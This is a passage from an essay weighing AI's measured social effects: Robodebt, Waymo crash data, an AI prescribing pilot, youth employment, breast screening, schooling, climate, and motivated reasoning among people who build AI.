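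Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records generally covered the whole year. If someone didn't supply payslips, some of them years old, the system wrongly spread the year's earnings evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claims A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits stop at that level, the system calculates that she was never entitled to any and bills her A$6,500 (13 × A$500), although she owes nothing. Averaging caused no such error for someone with a steady wage all year, so the method mostly failed people with irregular work, who were also the people most likely to need benefits for part of the year.

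In November 2019, the government conceded in court that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. In 2021, the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", and found that government lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves while the government was pursuing them for debts. By the commission's figures, the scheme cost the government over half a billion dollars more than it saved. In 2025, the government agreed to pay the victims a further A$475 million.

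Robodebt used division rather than machine learning, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of modern AI, but it is good evidence for assessing a system group by group. If officials had checked a few hundred debts against the payslips of people with irregular incomes, they would have found the problem before sending hundreds of thousands of demands. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis could have missed much of the harm, because it would have treated the A$751 million as a transfer between Australians, which cancels out.

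### Driverless cars

McQuillan (2023), in *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, generalizes from automated welfare and similar cases. He thinks people should stop mentioning AI's potential for good every time they discuss its harms, because the benefits are "still speculative" while researchers have demonstrated the harms. That was a fair response to many promises made in 2023, but it was too sweeping even then, since biologists had been using AlphaFold's predictions for two years. McQuillan also doesn't meet his own standard when he argues that AI's real product is insecurity for workers and benefit claimants, because individual cases can't establish a claim about whole societies.

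Driverless cars now provide a measurable benefit. Waymo publishes its crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the about 58 that average human drivers would have been in over the same distance.

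Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts their injury rate upwards. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 75% instead of 82%.

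A company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, have reached similar results. To account for unreported crashes, the company's study added crashes to the human total, while Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed crashes from the companies' total. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Of these, 64 involved Waymos with no driver.

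| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, through June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| Cyclists | 86% fewer injury crashes | No clear difference, from only 3 crashes |

The two methods give different rates but almost the same reduction, so the result is unlikely to come from how either team handled unreported crashes. However, this result applies only to Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that companies report their data inconsistently, so their safety claims can't be judged by a common standard, and Waymo's rivals publish few or no figures on how far their cars drive.

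Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected doubts from other researchers. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymos had mostly driven on slow streets. Teoh and colleagues' data suggest that this difference matters even leaving freeways aside, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's adjustment for location probably corrects for some of this difference, but not all.

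Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymos in California are empty for about half their miles, so there are fewer people inside who could be hurt. This must explain part of the fall in injuries, but probably not most of it. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo found that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

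Each software update may also change how the cars drive. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software on all its cars. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the company's crash statistics would not reveal the problem. An assessor who considered schoolchildren as a separate group would be more likely to look for it.

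Nobody knows yet whether Waymos kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles, although Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. But a fleet with exactly the average death rate would have two or more deaths over that distance about 47% of the time, so the comparison is almost no evidence either way. Koopman said in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that it will take a billion miles to find out, and has said two billion elsewhere. Waymo agrees that it doesn't have enough miles to tell.

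### Victims with names, beneficiaries without

In September 2026, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries because of its cars. Nobody can identify these people, because the number is the difference between the injury crashes Waymo would expect of human drivers and those its cars actually had, assuming one injured person per crash. Since this is a net figure, Waymos may have avoided 841 crashes and caused no new ones, or avoided 900 and had 59 that a human driver would have prevented.

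Driverless cars can hurt people whom a human driver would have spared. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise. A human would probably have stopped, but the robotaxi drove another 20 feet to the curb, dragging the pedestrian along. Similarly, if driverless cars one day halved American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 20,000, the 20,000 might well include people who would have lived if everyone had kept driving. Someone who judges by people's prospects can accept this as long as each person's risk falls, so it matters that there is still little evidence on cyclists.

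A person dragged along a street by a car gets far more attention than 841 people who got home safely and never knew they had been in danger. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes, the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to shut down driverless programs. If those programs would have become as safe as Waymo's, shutting them down probably led to more injuries than it prevented. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

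This is a danger for anyone who judges by concrete effects, but the fourth step of the procedure can guard against it. Pedestrians in Phoenix are an identifiable group even if nobody knows which of them a Waymo spared. A list of effects should therefore include their lower risk as well as the people the cars hurt, rather than only individuals who can be named.

The harm of *not* using a system is even easier to miss, because nobody files a report when a patient goes without a tool that would have helped. A decision to reject a system should therefore get the same assessment as a decision to launch one. A hospital that rejects the AI interpreter, for example, should find out how many of its patients then sign forms they don't understand. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modeled this choice for driverless cars and found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers early would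 prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That is a good argument against waiting for perfection, but it applies only to companies whose cars are already safer than human drivers.

### The first 500 patients

Regulators don't have to choose between banning a system and releasing it to everyone. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and that supervision loosens in stages:

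1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week.

This is a sensible way to find common mistakes while few people are at risk. If the AI made a serious mistake with 1 patient in 200, there would be a 39% chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients, and a 92% chance by the 500th. But if it made one with 1 patient in 10,000, the chance by the 500th would be about 5%. A clean record after 500 patients would therefore be reassuring about acne creams, where mistakes are rarely disastrous, but not about drugs that can kill.

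Doctors' reviews can show whether the AI prescribes what a doctor would have prescribed, but not whether patients are better off. To find that out, someone would have to compare the patients with similar people who had to wait for an appointment or who treated themselves.

### What no single product causes

Some effects only appear when many systems are in use. If a thousand AI products each take over a small part of a junior lawyer's work, assessing any one of them won't reveal that together they have closed the profession to beginners. Similarly, assessing one image generator won't reveal how all of them together affect people's trust in photographs.

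People can at least partly calculate how robotaxis affect traffic safety. Zipper warns that robotaxis may be pleasant enough to increase total driving, and therefore crashes, even if each mile is safer. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit. But the result depends on what each ride replaces. By Waymo's figures, a human-driven mile is about 5.6 times as likely to involve an injury crash as a Waymo mile. A ride therefore reduces the risk if the passenger would otherwise have driven herself, even if the car also travels an empty mile for every mile she rides. It adds to the risk if she would otherwise have taken a bus that was running anyway.

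Assessors can deal with some of these effects by choosing a larger unit, such as all the robotaxis in one city, but that wouldn't reveal much yet. The New Republic reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, but the whole country has fewer than 4,000 robotaxis among 285 million registered vehicles, too few to expect a change in a city's total. For an effect like lost trust in photographs, there may be no place without AI to use as a comparison. Judging systems one at a time can't replace sector-wide evidence about such effects.

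As with the bypass, someone with a list of effects still has to make a decision. A city council might learn that robotaxis injure fewer pedestrians and give blind residents more independence, but also put taxi drivers out of work and sometimes pass stopped school buses. Consulting these groups is unlikely to produce agreement, because taxi drivers and blind residents may want opposite things.

But separate results often suggest options besides yes and no. Until Waymo fixes the fault, the council could ask for the cars to stay away from schools when buses are running. The hospital could use the AI for its Spanish speakers and keep the telephone interpreters for its Tigrinya speakers. Even the total number of patients who understand their forms would then be higher, at 890 of the 1,000 compared with 860 if everyone got the AI.

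## What is known about AI's effects, and can they be added up?

Effects that no single product causes can show up only in evidence about a whole field, such as employment or health. Researchers have published many such studies. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) surveys the studies published since 2010. It covers 1,291 studies selected from 6,655 records, with 523 about the environment and 768 about human well-being.

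Each study was classified as positive, neutral or negative by the balance of good and bad effects it reported. Of the environmental studies, 82% were positive and 8% negative. Of the well-being studies, 44% were positive and 46% negative.

These percentages reflect what researchers chose to study more than AI's overall effect. Most of the environmental studies (58%) are about particular applications, such as software that helps to run an electricity grid. Of these, 92% are positive, as one would expect, since people usually build such software to help the environment. Only 11% of the environmental studies look at systemic effects, such as people using more of something because AI has made it cheaper, and just 53% of those are positive. The remaining studies are about the resources needed to make and run AI, and 69% of them are positive. If the three kinds of study had been equally common,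 with the same share of positive results in each, the overall figure would have been about 71% instead of 82%. The topics are also narrow, with 72% of the studies dealing with energy use or carbon dioxide and fewer than 5% with water.

Studies of well-being are evenly split overall, but their findings differ widely by topic. Those on income and health are mostly positive (55% and 51%), while those on inequality and social cohesion, which includes trust and misinformation, are mostly negative (57% and 51%). Employment studies also lean negative (48%). But only 28% of the well-being studies are quantitative, and about two thirds of the health studies are conceptual, so the percentages often reflect what researchers expect rather than observed effects on people.

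Even a perfect classification would not measure AI's impact. Suppose that ten studies each find an AI application that saves 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide, and one study finds that AI-driven advertising adds a million tons. Then 91% of the studies are positive, although AI has added 990,000 tons overall. Luna Carmeno and colleagues don't claim that a classification measures impact, and they say that the literature is not a neutral overview of AI's impacts. Their main searches stopped at the end of 2024, so few of the studies can be about the systems that people use now. Learning how large the effects are requires looking at the best individual studies.

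### Work

The most detailed American evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. (Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the estimate of how much Americans would need to be paid to give up AI.) The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, then compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

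Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

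Companies hired fewer young people for these jobs, rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. AI may therefore have helped experienced workers while making it harder for beginners to find a first job.

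The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not the share of them that AI has put out of work. Suppose that without AI, 100 young people would have had exposed jobs and 100 would have had other jobs, and that because of AI, five would-be programmers become nurses. Nobody is unemployed, but 95 people now have exposed jobs and 105 have other jobs. The gap is almost 10% because each person who switches lowers one number and raises the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, although it grew in every older age group.

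It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated a causal effect. Rising interest rates don't seem to explain it. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group, and this figure hardly changes after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. But adjusting for the share of workers with a college education cuts it to about 9 points. This adjustment can't show whether the market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or whether AI weakened it, since the exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree.

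Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that AI did not cause the 16% decline reported in an earlier version of the Stanford paper. One reason for doubt is that employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this but point out that the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have fallen well below it since. A simple return to normal is therefore a less likely explanation.

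In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, these hires fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

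Fewer young people also left their jobs, so this does not mean that there are 75,000 fewer jobs. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If a company with 100 employees normally replaces 20 of them each year, and only 15 leave, it can hire a quarter fewer people without shrinking. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between companies that use AI intensively and other companies. In this situation, the people who lose are those looking for a first permanent job, even if nobody is dismissed.

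Statistics Canada found almost the opposite pattern when it compared hiring in the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026 (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs where AI could replace people.

| | United States | France | Canada |
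|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Measure | Full-time employment | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| More exposed jobs | Down 11% | Down 28% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The three teams disagree partly because they measured different things. A 16-year-old's summer job in a café can affect the Canadian figures but not the American or French ones. The Canadian team also separated jobs in which AI is likely to replace people from those in which it is likely to help them, while the American figures in the table include both. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, said the effects of US tariffs and swings in immigration are hard to separate from those of AI. He also warned against blaming AI for the fall in the hiring rate for coding jobs from 2.5% to 1.9%, because the rate had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021,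 when companies may have hired too many people.

Differences between the countries probably don't explain everything. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed Canadians have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while workers in both groups have lost or left their jobs at about the same rate. That looks more like the American result. But the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so other causes must account for at least some of the change.

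Less is known about who has gained. Genre and Parpais report on a survey of some 7,000 French companies in early 2026. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but the companies reported only limited productivity gains. They expected larger gains within three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, but did not expect to cut their prices significantly. If they are right, most of the gains will go to owners, and perhaps to staff, rather than to customers.

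The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. This seems right. There is reasonable evidence that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, and good evidence that it had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, but neither finding shows whether workers as a group are better or worse off.

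### Breast cancer screening

Medical researchers can often avoid these problems by randomly assigning patients to care with or without AI. The MASAI trial in Sweden did this with about 106,000 women who came for breast cancer screening in 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas.

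| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | About 53,000 | About 53,000 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | About 61,000 | About 110,000 |

The third row, which the researchers published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was the main test. Cancers that turn up between screenings include some that radiologists missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. But the researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse than a second radiologist, and they succeeded.

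The screening program benefited most clearly, since it needed 44% fewer readings, and many of the women whose cancers were found earlier probably benefited too. A few of the 76 additional cancers, 23 of which had not spread into the surrounding tissue, would probably never have caused any trouble. Doctors usually can't tell which ones are harmless, so some women may have had surgery they didn't need. The trial was not designed to find out whether AI screening saves lives.

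The net effect here is arguably good, at least for a screening program like Sweden's. The AI found more cancers with hardly any more false alarms, and it freed up radiologists, who are in short supply there. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each scan, so an American clinic that adopted the same system would have no second reading to eliminate.

The trial was too short to show how AI affects doctors' own skills. Researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics started using it for other patients. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of these examinations before the change and 22% after. The patients weren't assigned at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop. If the doctors did become less skilled, patients would be worse off whenever the AI was unavailable.

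### Learning

Experiments in schools have tested what happens when students lose access to AI they had been using. In a study that began in 2023, researchers randomly divided nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey into three groups for math practice. One group had only their textbooks and notes. Another could also use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. The third had a version that gave hints, which teachers had helped to write, instead of complete answers.

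During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those with textbooks, and students with the hints did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks, while those who had received hints scored about the same as the textbook group. The ordinary chatbot therefore made students worse at math even though it raised their practice scores. The hints prevented this harm but didn't improve exam scores.

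An experiment in Ghana had a better result. It tested an AI math tutor called Rori with about a thousand pupils in 11 schools. Those who used it for an hour a week over eight months learned considerably more than those who didn't. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* describes the gain as equivalent to a year of schooling, at a fraction of the usual cost. However, the pupils used Rori in addition to their normal math lessons, so they got an extra hour of math a week. An extra hour with a human teacher or a workbook might have helped too. The study shows that an extra hour with the tutor is better than no extra hour, which is useful to a school that can't afford more teachers, but it doesn't show that AI teaches better than the alternatives.

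Neither study shows whether AI currently helps or harms students in general, because that depends on how they use it. The Center for Global Development article argues that harmful uses are far more common than beneficial ones. It cites an Indian survey in which only 6% of students who used educational technology relied on specialized learning tools, while 67% used WhatsApp, which has a general-purpose chatbot. But students can also use WhatsApp to ask a friend about homework, and Rori runs on WhatsApp. The article also cites a Pew survey in which 54% of American teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, which includes asking for an explanation as well as copying an answer. Nearly 60% said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, but this is what teenagers believe about each other.

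The article adds that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, interviewed more than 500 people, reviewed the evidence, and concluded that AI in education currently does more harm than good. Brookings's January 2026 report words this a little differently, saying that the *risks* of generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits. Brookings called the exercise a "premortem", which means imagining that a project has failed and asking why. That is a sensible way to find dangers early, but people asked to imagine failure will naturally think of more risks than benefits. The conclusion is a considered judgment by people who know schools well rather than a measurement of how much students have gained and lost.

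The evidence therefore supports two narrow net judgments. Giving students a chatbot that does their math practice for them is worse than giving them a textbook. Adding a specialized tutor to normal lessons can be well worth the money where teaching is scarce. Nobody has measured how many students learn in each way, or what happens to them as adults, so it is unknown whether the harm from the first use outweighs the benefit of the second worldwide.

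### Climate

Technology companies often say that AI will cut more greenhouse gas emissions than it causes. One well-known version is that AI could reduce global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Google promoted this figure in a 2023 report with the Boston Consulting Group. The consulting firm had published the figure in a 2021 article, basing it on experience with clients. Outsiders can't check that experience, and emission cuts at a few companies are weak evidence for a claim about the whole world.

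Stern, Romani and colleagues have since made more careful estimates in *Green and intelligent* (2025). They estimated that by 2035 AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons a year, while AI and data centers would emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tons. Even the lowest estimate of the savings is twice the highest estimate of the emissions. But the savings depend on what people do, such as eating more meat substitutes after AI has helped improve them.

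The International Energy Agency (IEA) was more cautious in *Energy and AI* (2025). It estimated that existing AI applications could save about 1.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year by 2035 if companies and governments adopted them widely, but said that nothing currently guaranteed they would. Data centers were responsible for about 180 million tons a year, and the IEA expected this to rise to 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew faster.

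These figures give a rough break-even point. If the savings are proportional to adoption, they offset 300 million tons of emissions once adoption reaches about a fifth of the IEA's scenario (0.3 / 1.4), and 500 million tons at just over a third. Those are fairly low levels of adoption, and the true break-even point may be even lower, because data centers also do a lot of non-AI work. But the calculation leaves out any emissions that AI causes elsewhere. For example, oil companies use AI to find and extract oil, and cheaper driverless rides could lead to more traffic. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found no study that explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens high-emission industries such as fossil fuels. They also cite an analysis in which models whose makers disclosed nothing about environmental impact accounted for 84% of the use of leading language models.

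*The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the most critical recent analysis, examined 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. Ketan Joshi wrote it for several environmental groups. About a quarter of the claims cited academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. Joshi found no case in which a popular generative AI product, such as ChatGPT, had led to a substantial and verified cut in emissions. The groups that commissioned the report already had a view, as Google did, but anyone can check whether a company cited evidence for its claims.

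Joshi also pointed out that most of the promised savings come from older and smaller kinds of AI, such as programs that forecast how much power a wind farm will produce. The rapid growth in electricity use comes largely from generative AI. An electricity company can run its forecasting program whether or not anyone builds a larger chatbot, so the savings from forecasting don't justify the chatbot's emissions. A defender of generative AI could reply that chatbots might help engineers invent better batteries, or that revenue from chatbots funds chips and research that other kinds of AI also use. Either benefit could be important, but the defender would then have to estimate it rather than cite the savings from forecasting.

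AI may therefore cut more emissions than it causes, but this has not been proven. Calling AI a climate disaster is also premature, because all the world's data centers together cause only around 0.5% of carbon dioxide emissions from energy, though their share is growing.

### Why the results don't add up to a total

Someone who wants to know AI's net social benefit would have to combine these results with many others, including the evidence on driverless cars, automated welfare systems and what chatbots are worth to their users. The first difficulty is that the results are in different units. Breast screening produces a number of cancers, the Turkish experiment a percentage on an exam, and the climate studies tons of carbon dioxide. Economists can put a price on each, but the studies differ in more than their units:

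| | What researchers have measured | What is mostly forecast or unknown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Fewer openings for young people in some jobs | Productivity gains, and who gets them | Jobs that are less exposed to AI |
| Breast screening | Cancers found, radiologists' time | Lives saved, needless treatment, lost skills | Two radiologists |
| Learning | Math scores after weeks or months | Adult skills and earnings | Textbooks, or no extra lesson |
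| Climate | Electricity that data centers use | Most of the savings, and AI's effect on other industries | A world without the applications |

In work and climate, researchers have measured some of AI's harms, while the benefits are largely forecasts. Counting only measured effects therefore makes AI look bad in both fields. It makes AI look good in breast screening, where the benefits appeared within two years and the likely harms are harder to detect. If forecasts are ignored, the assessment of a technology depends on which of its effects come first. But treating forecasts as measurements would reward whoever makes the boldest predictions.

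The results also can't be added together because they measure AI's effects against different baselines. The American employment study compares jobs exposed to AI with less exposed ones. If AI also affects the less exposed jobs, for instance by making the whole economy richer or by sending more applicants to them, the comparison can't measure AI's total effect. The Swedish trial compares AI with two radiologists, so it can't be used to value AI in a country that has no radiologists to spare.

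Adding up the effects would count some of them twice. The hours that Swedish radiologists save could count as a benefit to health care and again as a rise in productivity. A student who would demand $100 to give up her chatbot for a month adds $100 to the estimated gains of AI users. If she values it because it does her homework, the same use may also show up as a loss in a study of learning. The total should include both the convenience and the lost knowledge only if her $100 doesn't already account for the loss. A student who knew she was falling behind would presumably ask for less.

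Uncertainty about AI's effect on carbon emissions amounts to roughly $300 billion a year in climate damage. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $190. In the IEA's scenario of wide adoption, AI would save a net 1.1 billion tons a year by 2035, which would avoid about $209 billion of damage. If nobody adopted the applications that cut emissions and data centers grew quickly, the data centers would instead cause about $95 billion of damage. The difference between these outcomes is considerably more than the $172 billion that researchers estimated AI is worth to its American users, but the two figures can't simply be added because they cover different years and different parts of the world. A full total would also have to account for effects such as inequality, trust and the risk of a catastrophe.

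A total may still be possible in principle. If AI cured most cancers or caused a war, we could tell whether its net effect was good or bad without a precise sum. A rough total could also be good enough if every large unknown pushed it in the same direction. At present they don't, because productivity and medical research could add enormous benefits, while lost skills and disrupted careers could do great harm.

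A net judgment is defensible for AI-supported breast screening in programs like Sweden's and for a few specific uses in schools. It is not yet defensible for AI's effects on work, education as a whole or the climate, and so not for all of AI's effects combined. Anyone who says that AI's benefits already outweigh its harms, or the reverse, is guessing about the largest effects.

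## Does believing in a greater good distort the judgement of those who build AI?

People who have to guess about AI's largest effects may guess what they want to be true. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, which means reasoning toward a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Someone who builds AI has an obvious reason to want it to be good for the world, while a translator losing clients to it has a reason to want the opposite.

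Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people accept a conclusion they want to believe only if they can build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. Their bias affects which memories and ideas they use to build that case. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may remember her good grades more easily than her bad ones, and invent a theory about why someone with her personality is bound to succeed. She feels objective and doesn't notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

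If Kunda is right, vague claims leave more room for motivated reasoning than precise ones. An engineer who hopes an AI interpreter works will find it hard to keep believing it does if half of the Tigrinya-speaking patients don't understand their forms. But if she hopes AI will benefit humanity, she can count almost anything in its favour, even cures nobody has found yet. And if the benefit she imagines is large enough, it will seem to outweigh any harm she admits. The same goes for a critic who believes AI is ruining society.

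More information doesn't necessarily reduce bias. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favored their own side more when they had background information about the dispute. The extra facts probably gave each side more to choose from.

### Two sides of one lawsuit

This bias is hard to study in real companies because people choose where they work. Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning people to a side at random.

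Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000. One student represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and earned a reward for coming close. The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes. In the 26 pairs who received no special instructions, the motorcyclist's side guessed on average $21,783 more than the driver's side, though the judge had awarded only $30,560. Nine of these pairs failed to settle.

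*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which tested whether knowing one's side causes the problem. Some participants learned their side before they read the case, while others read it and made their guesses first. About 28% of the first group's negotiations failed, compared with 6% of the second group's. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication that also found fewer settlements among people who knew their side from the start. The effect was much smaller, however, so its direction is better established than its size.

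Law students do the same even when they are only arguing for a client. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 students who held mock Supreme Court arguments about insider trading. Over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued against it. Most of the students had learned their side less than an hour before.

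Experience and money at stake do not always stop people from convincing themselves of the side they argue for. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 competitive debaters from 58 countries at tournaments that assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, debaters were already more likely to believe factual statements that helped their side. They were also more confident that other teams arguing for that side would win. Offering a €50 bonus for accuracy instead of €5 did not remove either bias. More experienced debaters were less biased about facts, but just as overconfident in their side's case. However, the effects were only about a fifth as large as those in laboratory studies.

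Some of these people may not have been reasoning from a motive. Spamann points out that the bias can persist after people give up their role and no longer have any reason to favor it. They may have spent more time thinking about their own side's arguments, as the debaters did. How to tell motivated reasoning from other kinds of bias is an unsolved problem, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025). The difference matters because an employee who spends every day thinking of uses for a chatbot will know more good examples than bad ones, and selling her shares in the company wouldn't change that.

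### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a comfortable belief by avoiding evidence against it. Kuang, Dana and Weber tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. Participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. Given this choice, 74% took the equal split (results summarized in Spiekermann, 2013, *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*).

In another version, participants still got $6 for the first option and $5 for the second, but didn't know what the stranger would get. Taking the $6 was equally likely to leave the stranger $1 or $5, and participants could find out which for free by clicking a button. 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, only 25% took it.

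*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in an experiment designed to rule out other explanations. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% avoided the information, and that people acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when they were given it.

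Some participants may sincerely think that fairness demands less of them when they are unsure of the consequences. But Spiekermann argues that people ought to find out when doing so is easy and matters to others, and the participants needed only one free click. A company that never tests its interpreter on Tigrinya speakers is in a similar position, since it can sell the product to hospitals without having to decide whether to fail those patients.

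### When cheating helps someone else

The lawsuit and the choice of $6 involve self-interest or loyalty to a side, while people who build AI often say they are doing it for others. Some researchers have tested whether acting for others makes people less honest, but findings in this field need extra caution. Journals have retracted several well-known papers on dishonesty because of problems with the data, including a 2012 paper that claimed people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top. *The truth about lies*, a review that pools many experiments, also found signs in almost every area of the field that studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

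Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people play a dice game. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number, then the second did the same, and both earned money if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would match in about 3 of 20 rounds. According to Pacific Standard's *We are all dirty dirty liars*, some second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, and second players still lied when only the first player could earn money.

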